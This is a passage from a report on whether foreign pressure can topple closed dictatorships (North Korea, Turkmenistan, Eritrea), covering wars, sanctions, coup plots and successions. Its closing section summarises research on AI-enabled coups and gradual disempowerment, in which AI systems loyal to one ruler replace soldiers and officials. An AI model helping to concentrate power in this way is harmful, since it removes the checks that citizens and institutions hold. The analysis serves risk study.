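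### Ethiopia's demand for a port

That alliance did not survive the Tigray war. Ethiopia has had no coast since Eritrea became independent in 1993, and Abiy Ahmed has repeatedly called this a threat to Ethiopia's existence. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia-Eritrea Border Clashes Raise Fears of Regional War* (2026), he has said that he prefers peaceful means but that Ethiopia could take the Eritrean port of Assab by force. Isaias moved closer to his old enemy, the TPLF.

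In September 2026 the TPLF and six other groups formed a coalition to overthrow Abiy (Kiruga, 2026, *Are Ethiopia and Eritrea already at war?*). Fighting began on 23 September, five days after the United States dropped its main sanctions on Eritrea. Ethiopia accused Eritrea of backing the rebels, and the two governments broke off diplomatic relations within about a week.

Several sources then reported Eritrean troops in Tigray, according to AFP's *Eritrean troops deploy in Ethiopia's Tigray region* (2026). The conflict monitor ACLED said Ethiopian drones had attacked some of them on the road, but the Associated Press could not verify this (*Eritrean soldiers entered northern Ethiopian towns, government-allied commander says*, 2026). In a letter of 8 October, Ethiopia's foreign minister accused Eritrea of an all-out invasion up to 60 kilometres deep and claimed the right of self-defence under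 the UN Charter, according to 于's *争了30多年的红海出海口，又要引发战争？* (2026). Eritrea denied the charge and asked the Security Council to condemn Ethiopia. During the previous war, Eritrea had denied for months that its troops were in Tigray before admitting they were.

If Isaias did send troops, fear of a much larger army did not stop him and may even have driven him to act. Tabikha's *Ethiopia and Eritrea edge closer to direct conflict as troops enter Tigray* (2026) cites a conflict monitor's view that Eritrea wanted to stop Ethiopian federal forces from reaching its border. Those forces and their local allies nevertheless took the border town of Zalambessa on 12 October, and by mid-November the two armies were within striking distance of each other, according to Reuters' *Ethiopia and Eritrea amass forces along border, heightening war fears, sources say* (2026).

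allAfrica's *Overnight Drone, Artillery Strikes Reported Around Badme Amid Ethiopian, Eritrean Military Buildup* (2026) reports that residents near Badme described drone strikes and heavy artillery through the night of 18 November. By then Ethiopia had driven the TPLF out of most of Tigray. This advance may have limited what Isaias could achieve there more than any threat did, because his allies were losing the territory they needed.

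Isaias has used the danger. The Eritrea Ministry of Information's *Nationals in various countries express readiness to contribute to national resilience* (2026) reported on 28 October that Eritreans at seminars in six countries, including Germany and Sweden, had promised to strengthen their unity and organisation. State media would probably have reported this whatever the audiences thought, so it is weak evidence of loyalty. But the Ethiopian threat is harder to dismiss as a pretext now than it was in 2018.

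In the model's terms, Ethiopia's interests and those of Isaias's domestic opponents are mostly misaligned. Most Eritreans, including many who would like Isaias to go, do not want Ethiopia to have Assab. An officer who removed him during this crisis might give Ethiopia its best opportunity to attack, and would be blamed for any territory Eritrea lost. Exiles who seek Ethiopian help make it easier for Isaias to describe his other critics as Ethiopian agents.

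Ethiopia has at least 20 times as many people as Eritrea, and Isaias has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally bound by treaty to fight for him, though mountains lie between the border and his capital. Washington had earlier warned against seizing a port, and in October US Secretary of State Marco Rubio reminded Abiy to respect his neighbours' territory, according to AFP's *Washington calls for 'de-escalation' by Ethiopia and Eritrea* (2026). The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, warned that a war would probably spread to the Red Sea and disrupt shipping.

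On 26 November Abiy told parliament that Ethiopia did not intend to invade Eritrea for access to the sea, but he warned of consequences if Eritrea kept arming his enemies. Magnus Taylor, a Crisis Group analyst, told the German broadcaster DW that if fighting with Eritrea began, Ethiopia would probably try to achieve all its aims there at once. Isaias therefore depends heavily on Abiy's restraint, as he once depended on Meles's.

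### Deterrence in Korea since 1953

North Korea's rulers are much better protected. The Korean War ended in July 1953 with an armistice, and neither side has tried to conquer the other since. The United States still keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and has promised to defend it. If the troops and the promise prevented a second North Korean invasion, they are the most valuable limit outsiders have placed on any of these rulers' conduct abroad.

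Kim Il-sung seems to have remained interested in another war. In April 1975, as South Vietnam was collapsing, he said at a banquet in Beijing that in a new war North Korea would lose only the demarcation line and gain a united country. China did not support an attack. Its reluctance and the presence of American troops probably both held him back, though it is hard to prove why a war did not happen.

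Neither prevented smaller attacks. North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968. North Korean agents bombed a visiting South Korean delegation in Rangoon in 1983 and blew up an airliner with 115 people on board in 1987. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. International investigators blamed North Korea, which denied it. Eight months after the sinking, North Korea shelled a South Korean island. South Korea has kept its reprisals small because a larger one might start a war.

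North Korea's artillery is the oldest reason an attack on the country would cause so many casualties. Half of all South Koreans live in or around Seoul, which is only about 50 kilometres from the border. In 1994, when Washington considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear site, American commanders expected a war to kill or injure 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first three months, according to the journalist Don Oberdorfer. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in 2020 that North Korean shelling alone could cause between 4,500 and more than 200,000 casualties, depending on the targets and whether it lasted minutes or an hour.

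An attacker would also have to worry about China. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces had almost destroyed North Korea when Chinese troops crossed the border and drove them back. Nobody knows whether China would intervene again, but its defence treaty with North Korea is still in force.

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, 53 years after the Korean War ended, so nuclear weapons cannot explain most of the regime's survival. They make Kim Jong Un less dependent on China and protect him personally. A September 2022 law calls for an immediate, automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces. Outsiders cannot tell whether North Korea could carry out such a strike, but a government planning to kill or capture Kim has to allow for the possibility.

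Military pressure has not changed how Kim rules at home. The United States and South Korea have used their forces to prevent an invasion, and have never seriously threatened war over prison camps or hereditary rule. Those forces also help the North Korean government justify its huge army, in which many men serve for nearly ten years.

The threat from the South may even protect Kim against his own officers. South Korea's constitution claims the whole peninsula, and if the government in Pyongyang collapsed, the South might take over. A general who overthrew Kim could therefore soon lose his own position and face trial in Seoul. This resembles the model's misaligned case, where insiders don't overthrow a ruler because they fear what foreigners would do next. But North Korea guards so thoroughly against coups that nobody can measure how much this fear adds to Kim's protection.

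### Dictatorships that foreign armies ended

Foreign force has ended several closed or personalist dictatorships, though readers could get the opposite impression from North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea, whose regimes have all survived.

| Ruler and year of fall | Who attacked | Protection against attack | Why the attacker did not hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol Pot, Democratic Kampuchea (Cambodia), 1979 | Vietnam, with Cambodian exiles | Chinese weapons and advisers, but no Chinese troops | Pol Pot's forces had been raiding Vietnam |
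| Idi Amin, Uganda, 1979 | Tanzania, with Ugandan exiles | A few thousand Libyan troops | Amin had invaded Tanzania |
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq, 2003 | The United States, Britain and allies | None | The American government had decided to remove him |
| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya, 2011 | NATO-led air forces, with Libyan rebels | None | Air strikes put few foreign soldiers at risk |

In all four cases the attack ended the regime, which is the last result on the outcome scale. Of the three countries in this report, only North Korea has had comparable fighting on its own territory, in 1950, when Chinese troops saved it.

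**Democratic Kampuchea** was more closed than any of the three surviving regimes. Pol Pot's communist movement, the Khmer Rouge, took power in April 1975, emptied the cities and abolished money. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died under its rule, out of a population of roughly 8 million. The regime traded little and had almost no foreign partner except China, so sanctions could have done little to it. Pol Pot ruled through a small party leadership, so the case is a better example of isolation than of purely personal rule.

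The Khmer Rouge also attacked Vietnam, which had a far stronger army. Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978 and took the capital, Phnom Penh, two weeks later. China, which backed the Khmer Rouge, attacked Vietnam in February 1979 to punish it, but the regime had already fallen.

In 1978 Pol Pot purged the officials and soldiers of Cambodia's eastern zone, and some of the survivors fled to Vietnam, which put them in charge of the new government. In the model, a ruler who faces a foreign threat makes himself safer by spending more on security, but Pol Pot's purges were so violent that they created an opposition Vietnam could use. Thousands of Pol Pot's fighters escaped to the hills along the Thai border, where China and Thailand supported them, and some fought on until the late 1990s.

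**Uganda** is the best case for comparing military force with an embargo, because Amin faced both within a month. He had seized power in 1971 from Milton Obote, who went to live in Tanzania. According to The Chanzo (2021), Amin feared that Obote would return in a counter-coup and tried to prevent this first by diplomacy and propaganda, and later by force.

Coffee earned Uganda 97 percent of its export income, so Amin looked unusually vulnerable to a boycott. The United States bought $158 million worth of Ugandan coffee in 1975–76 and $220 million in the first nine months of 1977, almost a third of the total, according to the Daily Monitor's *Illicit coffee trade saves Amin’s government from collapse*. Congress banned trade with Uganda on 10 October 1978, against the wishes of President Jimmy Carter's administration.

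On these figures, the ban could have cut Uganda's export income by at most about 32 percent (a third of 97 percent), and the real loss was probably smaller. The ban covered only direct trade, so Uganda could sell coffee to other countries, and American companies could still buy some of it through them. World coffee prices had also fallen far below their 1977 peak, which would have reduced Amin's income even without a ban.

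Amin's troops invaded north-western Tanzania less than three weeks after the ban. Tanzanian troops pushed them out and then marched into Uganda with Ugandan exiles, although African governments had agreed not to interfere in one another's affairs. The Tanzanians and the exiles captured Kampala, the capital, in April 1979. The ban may have left Amin with less money for his soldiers during the war, but six months was a short time for it to bring down a government, and the Tanzanian invasion is enough to explain his fall. Nobody can know whether the ban would eventually have removed him.

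**Iraq** is a rare case in which the same ruler can be compared in two wars. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait but left him in power. Shia and Kurdish Iraqis then rose against him, and he crushed them while American forces stood by, partly because Washington feared that Iraq would break up or that Iran would gain influence there. This is close to the model's misaligned case, in which a foreign state tolerates a dictator because it fears his replacement.

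Saddam then survived more than 12 years under one of the most complete trade embargoes of modern times. In March 2003 the United States invaded, and Baghdad fell in three weeks. Saddam had no protector in either war, and the country was just as open to tanks in 1991. Iraq's army was weaker in 2003, but the biggest difference was that the United States now aimed to remove him.

**Libya** shows that an attacker may need help from inside the country. Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. When Libyans rebelled in February 2011, he sent troops against them, and in March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution but abstained. NATO-led aircraft destroyed Gaddafi's tanks and artillery while rebels captured the towns. The rebels killed him in October.

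The air strikes in Libya were direct pressure, but they would probably not have ended the regime without people on the ground to take power. Libya also shows a limit of the model, in which the aligned ruler keeps foreigners out by tightening security. Gaddafi's assault on the rebels instead gave foreign governments their reason to intervene.

### The American attacks of 2026

The United States used force against two more governments in 2026. In January its troops captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York for trial. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days. The raid led to the ruler's replacement, the fourth result on the outcome scale, but did not in itself end the regime.

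The raid is important for personalist rulers because it put pressure directly on the ruler. It also shows that a regime can outlast its leader's removal if other people are ready to run the state, as Venezuela's ruling party and clear successor were. A regime that depended more on one man might not recover so easily, though his forces would also have more reason to keep fighting if they had no future without him.

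A country's location can raise the economic cost of attacking it, as the war with Iran shows. The Citizen's *US to lift Eritrea sanctions as Red Sea tensions reshape alliances* describes how the closure of the Strait of Hormuz severely disrupted oil supplies. Eritrea's position on the Red Sea gives it a weaker version of this protection, since a war there could disrupt shipping whether or not Isaias wanted it to. Iran's fate would still be a poor guide to that of the three closed regimes, because Iran has many institutions and far more foreign trade than they do.

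### How much the comparison can show

Pol Pot, Amin, Saddam and Gaddafi had neither a weapon that could deter invasion nor a foreign protector willing to send enough troops. Their terrain did little to slow the attackers on the way to the capital. At the end, none could count on an enemy's restraint, which Pol Pot and Amin had lost by attacking first. Kim has all four protections to some degree. Isaias has some protection from terrain and, for now, an enemy who is holding back.

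Four cases are too few to show how much any one protection matters. If 80 percent of closed or personalist dictatorships had neither a strong deterrent nor a protector that would fight for them, and attackers ignored both factors when choosing targets, the chance that all four fallen regimes would have neither is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If only half of such dictatorships had neither, the chance would be about 6 percent, and the pattern would be much stronger evidence that these protections matter. To learn which share is closer to the truth, researchers would have to include the unprotected dictatorships that nobody attacked.

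Turkmenistan has no nuclear weapons and no ally, and its desert would not stop a modern army, but no state has wanted to invade it. A ruler without protection is in danger only if another state decides to attack. Iraq is better evidence than the four cases taken together, because the same ruler survived one war and fell in another, which suggests that the attacker's aims made the difference.

Dictators also watch what happens to other dictators, so the cases influence one another. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had tricked Gaddafi into disarming so that it could attack him, and that North Korea had been right to build up its own forces. Foreign force ended Gaddafi's rule, but it probably made a disarmament agreement with Kim harder to reach.

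## The people these rulers still need

An invading army can defeat a dictator without help from his own people, but most other foreign pressure works only by changing what they do. North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea employ many soldiers, police and officials, but only a few of them could bring down their ruler by changing sides.

### How many people it takes

The best counts of security personnel are for North Korea. Gause's 2012 study for the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, an American research group, put the secret police at about 50,000 and the ordinary police at 210,000, with perhaps another 100,000 civilian staff. A third force, which looks for disloyalty among soldiers, had fewer than 10,000. These figures come mostly from defectors and South Korean and Japanese researchers. One Japanese source put the secret police at 70,000.

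By a rough estimate, North Korea has at least 300,000 to 600,000 neighbourhood informants, though nobody has counted them. Each neighbourhood unit covers 20 to 40 households and, according to Gause, contains at least one informant for the secret police and one for the ordinary police. The 2008 census found about 5.9 million households, which implies roughly 150,000 to 300,000 units. An army company of about 120 soldiers has another six or seven informants.

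| | North Korea | Turkmenistan | Eritrea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1.2 to 1.3 million | Under 40,000 | 150,000 to 300,000 |
| Police of all kinds | 270,000 to 370,000 | Perhaps 15,000 to 70,000 | Perhaps 11,000 to 54,000 |
| Civilian officials | Roughly 700,000, including some police | No reliable count | No reliable count; many are conscripts |
| Informants | At least 300,000 to 600,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
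| Essential supporters | 200 to 5,000 | Perhaps dozens to a few hundred | Perhaps a few dozen |

The police figures for Turkmenistan and Eritrea are guesses based on populations of 5 million and 3.8 million. The lower figures use the typical worldwide rate of 300 police per 100,000 people, and the higher ones use North Korea's rate. Eritrea also uses soldiers as police, and in 2012 it began giving rifles to civilians, some of them elderly, and sending them on patrol.

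Byman and Lind, in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, estimated that between 200 and 5,000 military leaders, party officials and bureaucrats kept Kim Jong Il in power. The figures for Turkmenistan and Eritrea are rougher and come from counting the posts that control troops, police, money or provinces.

North Korea's soldiers, police, officials and informants number roughly 2 to 3 million, about a tenth of the population and at least 400 for every essential supporter. The government can easily replace one conscript or informant, but it could not replace all of them if they stopped work at once. Foreign pressure can therefore endanger the ruler either by turning a few powerful people against him or by making very many ordinary people stop obeying. The regime works hard to prevent both the conspiracy needed for the first and the mass coordination needed for the second.

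The counts are also a poor guide to how well people do their jobs. Since private trade spread in the 1990s, North Koreans have bribed police and the heads of neighbourhood units. According to Gause, some of these heads avoid reporting problems for fear of drawing attention to their own neighbourhood.

### Why pressure rarely becomes defection

In 2010, Byman and Lind described tools that the Kims shared with many other dictators, including keeping certain social classes from forming. Business owners, clergy, students and workers have often led revolutions elsewhere. North Korea's government took over private businesses, suppressed the churches and put young people into a party youth league. If sanctions close a factory there, its workers have no union or church to organise through, and foreign sympathisers have no independent group to support.

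Ideology helps North Korea's government blame foreigners for the damage that foreign pressure does. One study that Byman and Lind cite estimated that political education took up 35 percent of elementary schooling. Propagandists also adapt to what people learn from abroad. By 2010 they admitted that South Korea was rich, but said that Southerners owed their comfort to Kim Jong Il because his strong army had prevented a war, a story that smuggled dramas showing Southern wealth do not contradict.

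In later research, Greitens and colleagues found that Kim Jong Un's propaganda treats the elite differently from everyone else. It urges villagers to grow food and serve in the army, but promises prosperity to people in Pyongyang and reminds them of their families' history with the Kims. Perhaps few officials believe all of this, but it shows them that they would lose their positions if Kim fell.

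Defection also endangers relatives. The state may punish a suspect's parents, children, uncles and cousins, with penalties ranging from a note on their records to imprisonment in a camp. So even a diplomat who has seen how foreigners live, and whom a foreign government would gladly take in, has to consider what could happen to the family he leaves behind.

Of a ruler's tools, buying the loyalty of elites is the most exposed to sanctions because it requires foreign money and imported goods. But a ruler can decide who goes without. When the United States cut off dollars to Panama in the late 1980s, the Panamanian government kept soldiers well paid and gave civil servants a substitute for cash. Byman and Lind therefore advised against broad sanctions on North Korea and recommended freezing its assets abroad and blocking luxury goods.

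A freeze of this kind had already been tried. In September 2005 the United States accused a bank in Macau, Banco Delta Asia, of laundering money for North Korea, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million. The North Korean government boycotted nuclear talks over it, tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and recovered the money in 2007. Its anger suggests that the freeze hurt, but no senior official is known to have turned against Kim Jong Il because of it. The amount was small, so a much larger freeze might still work. *Keeping Kim*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Byman and Lind, predicted that neighbouring countries would avoid the most effective sanctions for fear that the regime might collapse.

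Coup-proofing makes it hard for unhappy insiders to act. Kim Jong Il gave key posts to relatives and to graduates of one school for the children of revolutionaries. The school's graduates held 30 percent of the seats on the party's Politburo. Several agencies spied on the army and on one another. A Guard Command of about 50,000 men, with its own tanks and artillery, protected him from the regular army, and another 70,000 troops defended the capital. An officer whom a foreign government had won over would have to evade these agencies and get past these troops.

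The coup-proofing that protects Kim from indirect pressure may leave him weaker against an invasion. Commanders chosen for loyalty may be poor at fighting, and officers discouraged from talking to each other cannot easily coordinate. Byman and Lind expected North Korea's army to perform worse than its size suggested.

These tools may be signs of a strong regime rather than the cause of its strength, since a weak one could not run so many spies. Byman and Lind accept part of this objection, and their evidence cannot separate the two explanations. But informants do make a conspiracy harder, whatever allowed the regime to recruit them.

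#### The party under Kim Jong Un

Kim Jong Il relied heavily on the army and gave it great influence over policy. Kim Jong Un restored the party's control. According to Greitens, he began assembling a friendly elite several years before he took power, replacing his father's military supporters with party civilians. She points out that communist party regimes of this type tend to have fewer coups than other dictatorships, perhaps because they control soldiers through purges, party discipline and political officers.

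North Korea has political officers in its army down to company level, according to Bob Collins, a former adviser to American forces in Korea quoted in The Washington Times (2024). An army commander who wanted to move troops without permission would need those officers' help or silence.

The party also regulates and taxes markets that grew up outside its control, so traders depend on it for permission to work. Money from Russia and from hacking goes to the top of the state, and Kim can decide who shares it. This income makes insiders more dependent on him, whereas foreign trade might have created wealthy people who did not need him.

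Jieun Baek, who interviewed senior escapees for her book *Privileged but Powerless* (2026), thinks the elite is less loyal than it looks. According to the Asian Review of Books, she found that many obey out of fear and self-preservation, and that the most privileged are also the most closely watched. But they have helped run the system, and they expect to be punished if there is a revolution. Her interviewees left, so they are probably unhappier than those who stayed. Still, fear is enough to explain why widespread resentment may not lead to a coup.

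#### Control in Turkmenistan and Eritrea

The other two rulers use simpler versions of these tools. Turkmenistan's presidents move and dismiss officials so often that few can build a following. In 2004 Saparmurat Niyazov dismissed about 15,000 health workers and replaced many with conscripts. This badly damaged the health service but didn't weaken his hold on power.

Isaias Afwerki sometimes "freezes" Eritrean officials, leaving them with a salary but no job. They still depend on him and have no staff or soldiers to use against him.

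### Alleged plots in North Korea

The best-known North Korean coup plot may never have existed. Gause recounts a defector's claim that officers trained at the Soviet Union's Frunze Military Academy planned to stage a coup during a parade in April 1992. Another defector, a former colonel, said the government executed nearly 300 of the roughly 370 senior officers who had studied in the Soviet Union during the 1980s.

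But Kim Kwang-jin, a defector who belonged to the Pyongyang elite at the time, told The Washington Times that neither he nor outside analysts had established that anyone planned a coup. He thinks it more likely that some officers had talked too freely about changes in Russia. He places the worst of the terror in 1996 and 1997.

The role of foreigners is just as uncertain. North Korean intelligence officials said that Moscow had secretly built up a pro-Soviet group in the army. The defector who described the 1992 plot said that a former Russian intelligence operative had revealed it. If both claims are true, Russians helped the plotters and then helped to catch them. Kim Jong Il fairly clearly saw officers who had contact with a foreign country as dangerous, whether or not they had done anything.

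A second affair involved the 6th Corps, an army force near the Chinese border. Daily NK's *Remembering the Coup d'etat in 1996* says the corps's political officers planned to start an uprising in their province and then march on Pyongyang. It reports that about 40 people were executed and 300 severely punished. Gause dates the affair to 1995 and says the officers were smuggling steel to Japan. Other analysts suspect a quarrel over profits from trade with China. Foreign trade may have given these officers money of their own, but nobody has shown that a foreign government encouraged them to rebel.

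The investigation is an example of coup-proofing, because a plotter would have had to deceive or bribe two rival agencies. The provincial secret police reportedly dropped the case for lack of evidence, so their informant took it to the army's security bureau, which made the arrests.

In December 2013 Kim Jong Un had his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, arrested at a party meeting and executed four days later. Jang had been one of the most powerful men in the country and its main contact with China. The published verdict accused him of selling coal and other resources cheaply and of planning a coup. He supposedly meant to wait until the economy collapsed, become prime minister and win quick recognition from foreign governments, which saw him as a reformer.

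That is almost exactly how economic pressure is meant to work on an insider. Jang was about to be shot when he confessed, so his confession is poor evidence that he planned any of it, but the verdict suggests that Kim's government takes the possibility seriously. In 2018 the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported that Jang had discussed replacing Kim with his half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, on a visit to Beijing in 2012. Nobody has confirmed this. Kim Jong Nam, who had lived under Chinese protection, was killed with a nerve agent at a Malaysian airport in 2017. South Korea and the United States blame North Korea for the killing, which removed the most obvious replacement from within the family.

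Reports of North Korean purges are not always reliable. According to a South Korean report, North Korea shot its defence minister, Hyon Yong-chol, in April 2015, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that Pyongyang had not confirmed this. In February 2016, South Korean officials said that North Korea had executed its army chief, Ri Yong-gil, but he reappeared that May with new posts.

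### Arrests and a mutiny in Eritrea

Eritrea's G-15 came much closer to an open challenge from essential supporters. They were 15 of the 75 members of the ruling party's central council, including former ministers and a former army chief of staff. In May 2001 they published a letter asking Isaias to hold the party and national meetings he had postponed. The generals who commanded troops did not join them, and in September Isaias arrested the eleven who were in the country and had not recanted.

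European governments protested, and Eritrea expelled the Italian ambassador who had delivered their message. Other European countries then withdrew their ambassadors for some months, but Isaias did not free the prisoners. Outsiders had supported people with prestige but no soldiers, and only after Isaias had jailed them.

The next challengers did have soldiers. On 21 January 2013, more than 100 troops with tanks occupied the information ministry on Forto, a hill in Asmara. They made the director of state television read a demand on air that the government release political prisoners and apply the 1997 constitution, but the broadcast was cut off before he finished. No other large unit joined them, and the mutiny ended the same day. The government later arrested many suspected supporters, including a senior party official and a regional governor.

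UN sanctions had been in force for three years, but there is little sign that they caused the mutiny. The soldiers' demands were about how Isaias ruled, which the Security Council had not raised as an issue, and no foreign government is known to have helped them. The mutineers needed other commanders to hear their message and join them, so losing control of the broadcast probably hurt them more than any shortage of weapons.

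### An attack and a protest in Turkmenistan

On 25 November 2002 gunmen fired on Niyazov's motorcade in Ashgabat, but he was unhurt. The authorities blamed Boris Shikhmuradov, a former foreign minister who had joined the opposition abroad and secretly returned. He confessed on television, in words that sounded scripted, and was sentenced to life in prison. His family has had no reliable news of him since. Courts convicted about 60 people over the attack.

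Some exiles said the plotters had meant to capture Niyazov and force him to resign, while others suspected he had staged the attack. The government accused Uzbekistan of smuggling Shikhmuradov into the country, searched its embassy and expelled its ambassador. Uzbekistan denied involvement. Even if it did help him cross the border, he also needed support from the army or police, and no important part of either joined him.

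Ordinary Turkmens have had a little more success with narrower demands. On 17 June 2026 several hundred people, mostly women, gathered outside the provincial government building in Mary, in the south-east, after power cuts stopped their fans, refrigerators and water pumps in temperatures above 40 degrees. Police tried to disperse them, but they refused to leave. One protester warned that more than 2,000 would come if called, according to RFE/RL's *Rare Protest Hits Turkmenistan Amid Power Outages*. The governor came out and promised repairs within days.

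Inspectors arrived from the capital, and several officials reportedly lost their jobs over suspected abuses in distributing electricity (*Power Outages in Turkmenistan Lead to Dismissals as Blackouts Continue*, The Times of Central Asia, 2026). Residents said officials had taken payments to send power to businesses. The power cuts continued, and in July Radio Azattyk described the situation in the province as critical.

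Foreign governments had no known part in the protest, although the American-funded RFE/RL spread word of it. The protesters got a hearing because everyone in the district shared the grievance and could see that others did too. The demand was also safe to grant, since new transformers do not weaken the president. But that August, security officers in Turkmenabat detained shoppers who had complained about meat prices, according to Radio Azattyk.

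### When a ruler dies or steps aside

A succession gives insiders a reason to reconsider their loyalty, because the man who made them promises is leaving. North Korea prepared carefully for its first succession. Kim Jong Il had been his father's chosen heir since 1974 and took command of the army in 1991. No rival is known to have tried to take power when Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, even though the Soviet Union had collapsed and the famine was beginning.

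Kim Jong Un had far less time. He became heir in about 2009, first appeared in public in September 2010 and took over when his father died in December 2011. Byman and Lind had warned a year earlier that without proper preparation the elite might divide and the regime might collapse. The regime held together, so either the short preparation was enough or the elite's shared fear of collapse mattered more than Byman and Lind had thought. China quickly endorsed the new leader, which would have discouraged anyone hoping for its support against him.

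The people a new ruler needs in his first weeks can become the ones he most wants to remove. Seven senior officials walked beside the hearse with Kim Jong Un at his father's funeral. Within about two years he had executed, dismissed or demoted five of them, including Jang Song Thaek.

Turkmenistan had no prepared heir when Niyazov died in December 2006. The speaker of parliament should have become acting president under the constitution, but prosecutors opened a case against him and security chiefs helped Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov, a deputy prime minister, into the post. Berdimuhamedov won an election without real competition in February 2007. A few months later he dismissed Akmurad Rejepov, the head of the presidential guard, whom many credited with bringing him to power, and Rejepov went to prison.

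Foreign states could have offered recognition or gas contracts in return for a more open election, but they competed for the new president's goodwill instead. They had even less opportunity in 2022, because Berdimuhamedov was alive and in control when he handed the presidency to his son Serdar. The father has kept much of his influence. Radio Azattyk reported that the authorities cut off the internet in parts of Mary province while he visited in August 2026.

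In Eritrea, Isaias turned 80 in February 2026 and has named no successor. The unused constitution would let the legislature choose a president, but the legislature has not met for years. If he died, the generals, the party and the intelligence service would have to agree on a successor, and each might want foreign support. Outsiders could then have more influence than at any time since independence. They could also make matters worse, because Ethiopia might see a chance to take Assab and Egypt might back a candidate of its own.

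### Two isolated regimes that ended from inside

Francisco Macías Nguema ruled Equatorial Guinea from its independence from Spain in 1968 until 1979. His government killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps a third of the population fled. He kept much of the state's money at his home village and put relatives in charge of the armed forces.

Nigeria damaged Macías's income without trying to overthrow him. Nigerians had done most of the work on the cocoa plantations, and in 1976 Nigeria brought tens of thousands of them home because of how they were treated. Macías replaced them with forced labour, but cocoa production fell to a fraction of its earlier level. By 1979 soldiers were going without pay. When officers asked for their pay, he reportedly had several of them shot, including a brother of Teodoro Obiang, Macías's nephew, who commanded troops in the capital.

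Obiang overthrew Macías on 3 August 1979, and Macías was tried and executed the next month. Moroccan soldiers helped guard the new president. Spain sent aid, though accounts differ over how much it knew about the coup beforehand.

This is the closest any of these cases comes to the theory that a ruler who loses revenue stops paying his soldiers and falls to an insider. But the killing of a brother might have been enough on its own to cause the coup, and Macías had destroyed much of the economy himself. He had also made his relatives feel safer plotting against him than serving him, a mistake the Kims have mostly avoided. Power passed to another member of the family, Obiang, who went on to rule for more than four decades.

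Albania changed much more. Its communist leader, Enver Hoxha, broke with Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and finally, in 1978, China, Albania's last patron. The 1976 constitution also banned foreign loans. The system survived the break with China and Hoxha's death in April 1985, and his chosen successor, Ramiz Alia, kept it going for another five years.

By 1990 the economy was failing and communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe, as many Albanians knew from Italian and Yugoslav television. That July about 5,000 people climbed into foreign embassies in Tirana, the capital, and the government let them leave the country. In December students protested about power cuts and poor living conditions in their dormitories, then demanded political freedom. Alia met them and agreed to allow other parties. The communists won the first election in 1991 but lost power the following year.

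Outsiders helped by setting an example, sheltering people who fled and offering the aid and diplomatic ties that Alia wanted. But Albania's leaders made the decisive choice not to use their large security force to crush the students. A year earlier, they had seen Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, shot by his own side after his forces fired on crowds. North Korea's leaders watched the same events and tightened control. They also still had China next door, which sent escapees back.

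## If a ruler needed far fewer people

North Korea has at least 400 soldiers, police, officials and informants for every essential supporter who could help bring down Kim Jong Un. Foreign pressure has turned very few people in either group against him. But he still has to feed, pay and watch them all, and any of them might refuse an order. If AI could do their work, a future ruler might need hardly any of them.

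Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument most fully. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the economy going, which gives each of these people a little power. AI systems that obeyed only him could take over their work, and he could later replace even his closest allies.

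They are mainly concerned with democracies, where laws and courts might stop a leader from making military AI loyal to himself. A personalist ruler faces no such obstacle and lacks only the technology. The systems they described in April 2025 were well beyond any that existed then. These systems would outdo the best human experts at planning and weapons design, and would run robots that fully replace soldiers.

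*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes two ways in which a security force limits a government. The force can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do, and its members can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both limits. *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression*, a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, had already linked autonomous weapons to the theory of the winning coalition. A leader who can cheaply and reliably repress his supporters has less need to buy their loyalty.

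The argument also covers the economy. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects strikes and uprisings to lose their effect if machines do all the economic and military work. Davidson, in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), gives the example of soldiers who seized power in Ghana and eventually gave it up because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. But a ruler with capable enough AI might not need society's cooperation.

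Turkmenistan's ruler is already partly in this position, because gas brings in most of the state's foreign money and takes few workers to produce. A strike by teachers or shopkeepers would barely reduce that income.

### Other states as a check

In their Forethought paper, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss other countries mainly as a way to prevent a takeover. They suggest developing advanced AI and making its chips in several countries, so that no single government controls everything. Allied governments could also help oversee a large national AI project. They say little about what foreign states could do about a dictator who already had an automated army, but they warn that whoever seized power in the leading AI country might go on to control the rest of the world.

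In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that a state with no rivals left could last much longer than Nazi Germany, which rival powers conquered, or the Soviet Union, which they outcompeted. The same could be true of several powers if AI let them make deals that nobody could break, for example to divide up the world permanently. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar adds that a state might use threats to make others recognise its regime for ever.

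Foreign rivals can check a dictatorship by conquering it or by outperforming it, and North Korea's history gives little evidence that outperforming it works. South Korea has been far richer for decades, and many North Koreans know it, but the regime in Pyongyang has survived. Competition can bring down a government only if its leaders lose confidence or its people can act on what they see. Automation would make the people's views matter less, so outside pressure would have to rely more on conquest, or at least a credible threat of it.

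### What machines can do in late 2026

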